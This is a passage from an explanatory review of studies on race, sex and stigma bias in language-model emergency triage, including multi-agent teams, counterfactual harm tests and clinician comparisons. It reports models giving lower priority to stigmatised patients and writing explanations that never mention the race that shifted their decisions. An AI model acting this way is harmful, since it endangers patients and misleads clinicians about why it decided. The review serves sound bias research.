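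In all 20 kinds of team, the Black version of the patient got a slightly more urgent level on average than the White version. The gaps ranged from 0.02 to 0.07 levels. A gap of 0.05 means that, on balance, about five patients in 100 moved by one level. The researchers ran each kind of team three times. The Black version got the more urgent average in 57 of the 60 runs, and there was no gap in the other three. These are not 60 independent confirmations, because all the teams saw the same 120 cases, but chance variation in the models' answers would not easily explain the direction of the gap.

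Wang and colleagues' figures don't support their further claim that each model has some team structure that amplifies its bias. The average gap across the 20 combinations was 0.044 levels both before and after discussion. The gaps before discussion also varied widely between structures, from 0.022 to 0.086 for Mistral. The copies had not yet communicated at that point, so the structure could not have affected them. That spread must be random, and it is as large as the changes the paper attributes to teamwork.

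The discussion hid the source of the gap. Removing every mention of race before the final step changed the gap by at most about 0.02 levels, because the earlier answers already reflected it. When the researchers asked two of the models for written reasons, the Black and White versions got different levels in 62 of 720 paired runs, and none of the 1,983 explanations behind those differences mentioned race. The paper calls this laundering because each decision looks reasonable until someone compares it with the decision for the other version.

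The proposed remedy gives each copy of the model the same patient with a different race. When all five copies had access to each other's answers, the gap between copies given a Black patient and those given a White one shrank by 67 to 94 percent. This gap measures disagreement within the team, so it is not directly comparable with the gap between two final decisions. Leaving race out is simpler and guarantees a gap of zero, and it did not reduce accuracy in the same study.

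### When a changed answer is a harmful one

In a study published in October 2026, Philip Jarrett and colleagues at UT Southwestern Medical Center used patients' later outcomes to find out which changes in a model's answers did harm. They took records from Stanford and the Boston hospital and paired patients who seemed equally ill on arrival, only one of whom later deteriorated. They then asked three open models which patient in each pair should go first (UT Southwestern, *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases*, 2026).

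Suppose a model correctly puts the patient who needed care sooner first. The researchers then add one detail to that patient's record, such as frequent emergency visits, and the model chooses the other patient. The symptoms and the outcome have not changed, so the new choice is worse for the first patient. In an ordinary swap, the same change could have been an improvement.

The team made 221,556 comparisons with 18 kinds of detail, according to *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026). Describing the patient as a frequent visitor did harm in every model and at both hospitals, and moved the choice away from the patient who deteriorated in up to 9.4 percent of comparisons. A psychiatric history did so in up to 9.5 percent. Young and Matthews also list homelessness, age and substance use as harmful details. Race, language and insurance caused no consistent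 harm. These three serve as a rough control, suggesting that adding a detail does not by itself push a patient down the queue.

The null result for race is consistent with the gap in Wang and colleagues' teams. If the word "Black" makes a patient seem slightly more urgent, adding it to the description of the patient who will deteriorate does not harm that patient, but it could still harm someone else in the queue.

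The result for homelessness is more puzzling, since models in the label experiments usually treated homeless patients as more urgent. One possible reason is that a model rating a single patient can be cautious without ranking anyone else lower, while a model choosing between two patients has to put one second. Nobody has tested this explanation.

The researchers added the detail to the patient who they knew would get worse. If frequent visitors with given symptoms deteriorate less often than other patients, a model that lowers their priority would be right more often than wrong, yet it would still fail this test. The same applies to age, which is a real risk factor. The study therefore shows that these details can override signs of danger, but not that a model should always ignore them.

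Stigmatising phrases did 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harm than neutral ones, but these wording comparisons have a similar weakness. One pair contrasts "opioid use disorder, on maintenance therapy" with "active IV drug use, heroin, last use today", which changes the medical facts as well as the tone, as some of Huang and colleagues' edits did. Giving the second patient a lower priority is still hard to defend, because injecting heroin can cause an overdose or a serious infection, which if anything is a reason to see that patient sooner.

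### The same cases for doctors and chatbots

The most direct way to compare models with clinicians is to give both the same vignettes. In May 2023, Kim, Cai and colleagues entered 19 vignettes from earlier studies of doctors into ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard, varying the patient's gender, race and social status (*Assessing Biases in Medical Decisions via Clinician and AI Chatbot Responses*, 2023). They kept the first answer to each version.

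In one case, 52 percent of doctors recommended a clot-dissolving drug for a Black man with heart disease and 48 percent for a White man. One chatbot recommended it for the White man only. This looks like a stark bias, but a single answer can't be compared with a percentage. A chatbot that recommended the drug with exactly the doctors' probabilities would give the two men different answers

> 0.52 × 0.52 + 0.48 × 0.48 = 50 percent

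of the time.

In another case, 43 percent of doctors named isotretinoin as their first choice for a man with severe acne, compared with about a quarter for a woman, and both chatbots also favoured it for men. The study treats the right care as the same for both patients, but isotretinoin causes severe birth defects, so doctors have a good reason to hesitate before prescribing it to a woman who could become pregnant. The difference in treatment by doctors and chatbots may therefore be sound medicine.

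### Where models repeat human disparities and where they reverse them

With real records, most comparisons with clinicians are indirect: researchers set a model's results beside disparities that others have measured in hospitals.

| Decision | Pattern in human care | Pattern in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency, by race | Black patients often get less urgent levels | Often reversed, by small amounts |
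| Urgency, by sex | Women often get less urgent levels, especially for heart problems | Repeated by DeepSeek-V3.1 and Gemini-3-Flash; reversed by GPT-4o mini and two Claude 3 models |
| Pain treatment, by race | Black patients get less pain relief | Mostly absent in recent models |
| Urgency, by stigmatised history | Staff often take frequent visitors and psychiatric patients less seriously | Repeated |

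Zhang cites a study of more than five million emergency visits in which Black men were 41 percent more likely than White women to get too low an urgency level. Young and Matthews cite an earlier test of GPT-4 and Gemini on 40 real cases from the Boston hospital, in which neither race nor sex affected the pain ratings or the choice of opioid.

The two columns measure slightly different things. Hospital studies compare different patients and try to adjust for how ill they were, while the model studies compare two versions of the same patient. Some of the gap in the hospital studies could come from differences between patients that the records miss, and some could arise outside the triage decision.

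Lee and colleagues suggest that safety training may have caused the reversal for race by overcorrecting the models. This is plausible, and it would explain why stigma persists, since developers have probably trained models to be careful about race much more than about frequent emergency visits. Running the same pairs on a model before and after its safety training would test this explanation, but they did not do so.

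### Evidence from systems in use

There is very little evidence on whether vignette results predict differences in real care. Ashour and El-Banna (2026), in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning*, reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage published between 2010 and 2025. Its findings on equity were projections from assumptions, not outcomes observed in patients.

Hospitals have begun to measure the overall effects of AI triage tools. Xi (2026), in *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)*, summarises an evaluation of a tool in actual use. The tool helped nurses identify patients who needed critical care and shortened patients' time in the department. An average improvement like this can't show whether every group benefited equally. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) tests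 a consumer product, but with written vignettes rather than the product's real users.

A gap on vignettes could shrink in practice if nurses overrule the model, or grow if they trust it most when they are busy. To find out, a hospital could run the model on each arriving patient without showing staff the answers, once with the real record and once with the label changed. It could store both answers with the nurse's decision and the patient's outcome. If the hospital later showed the model's advice to only a randomly chosen group of nurses, it could test whether gaps in the stored answers predicted gaps in care.
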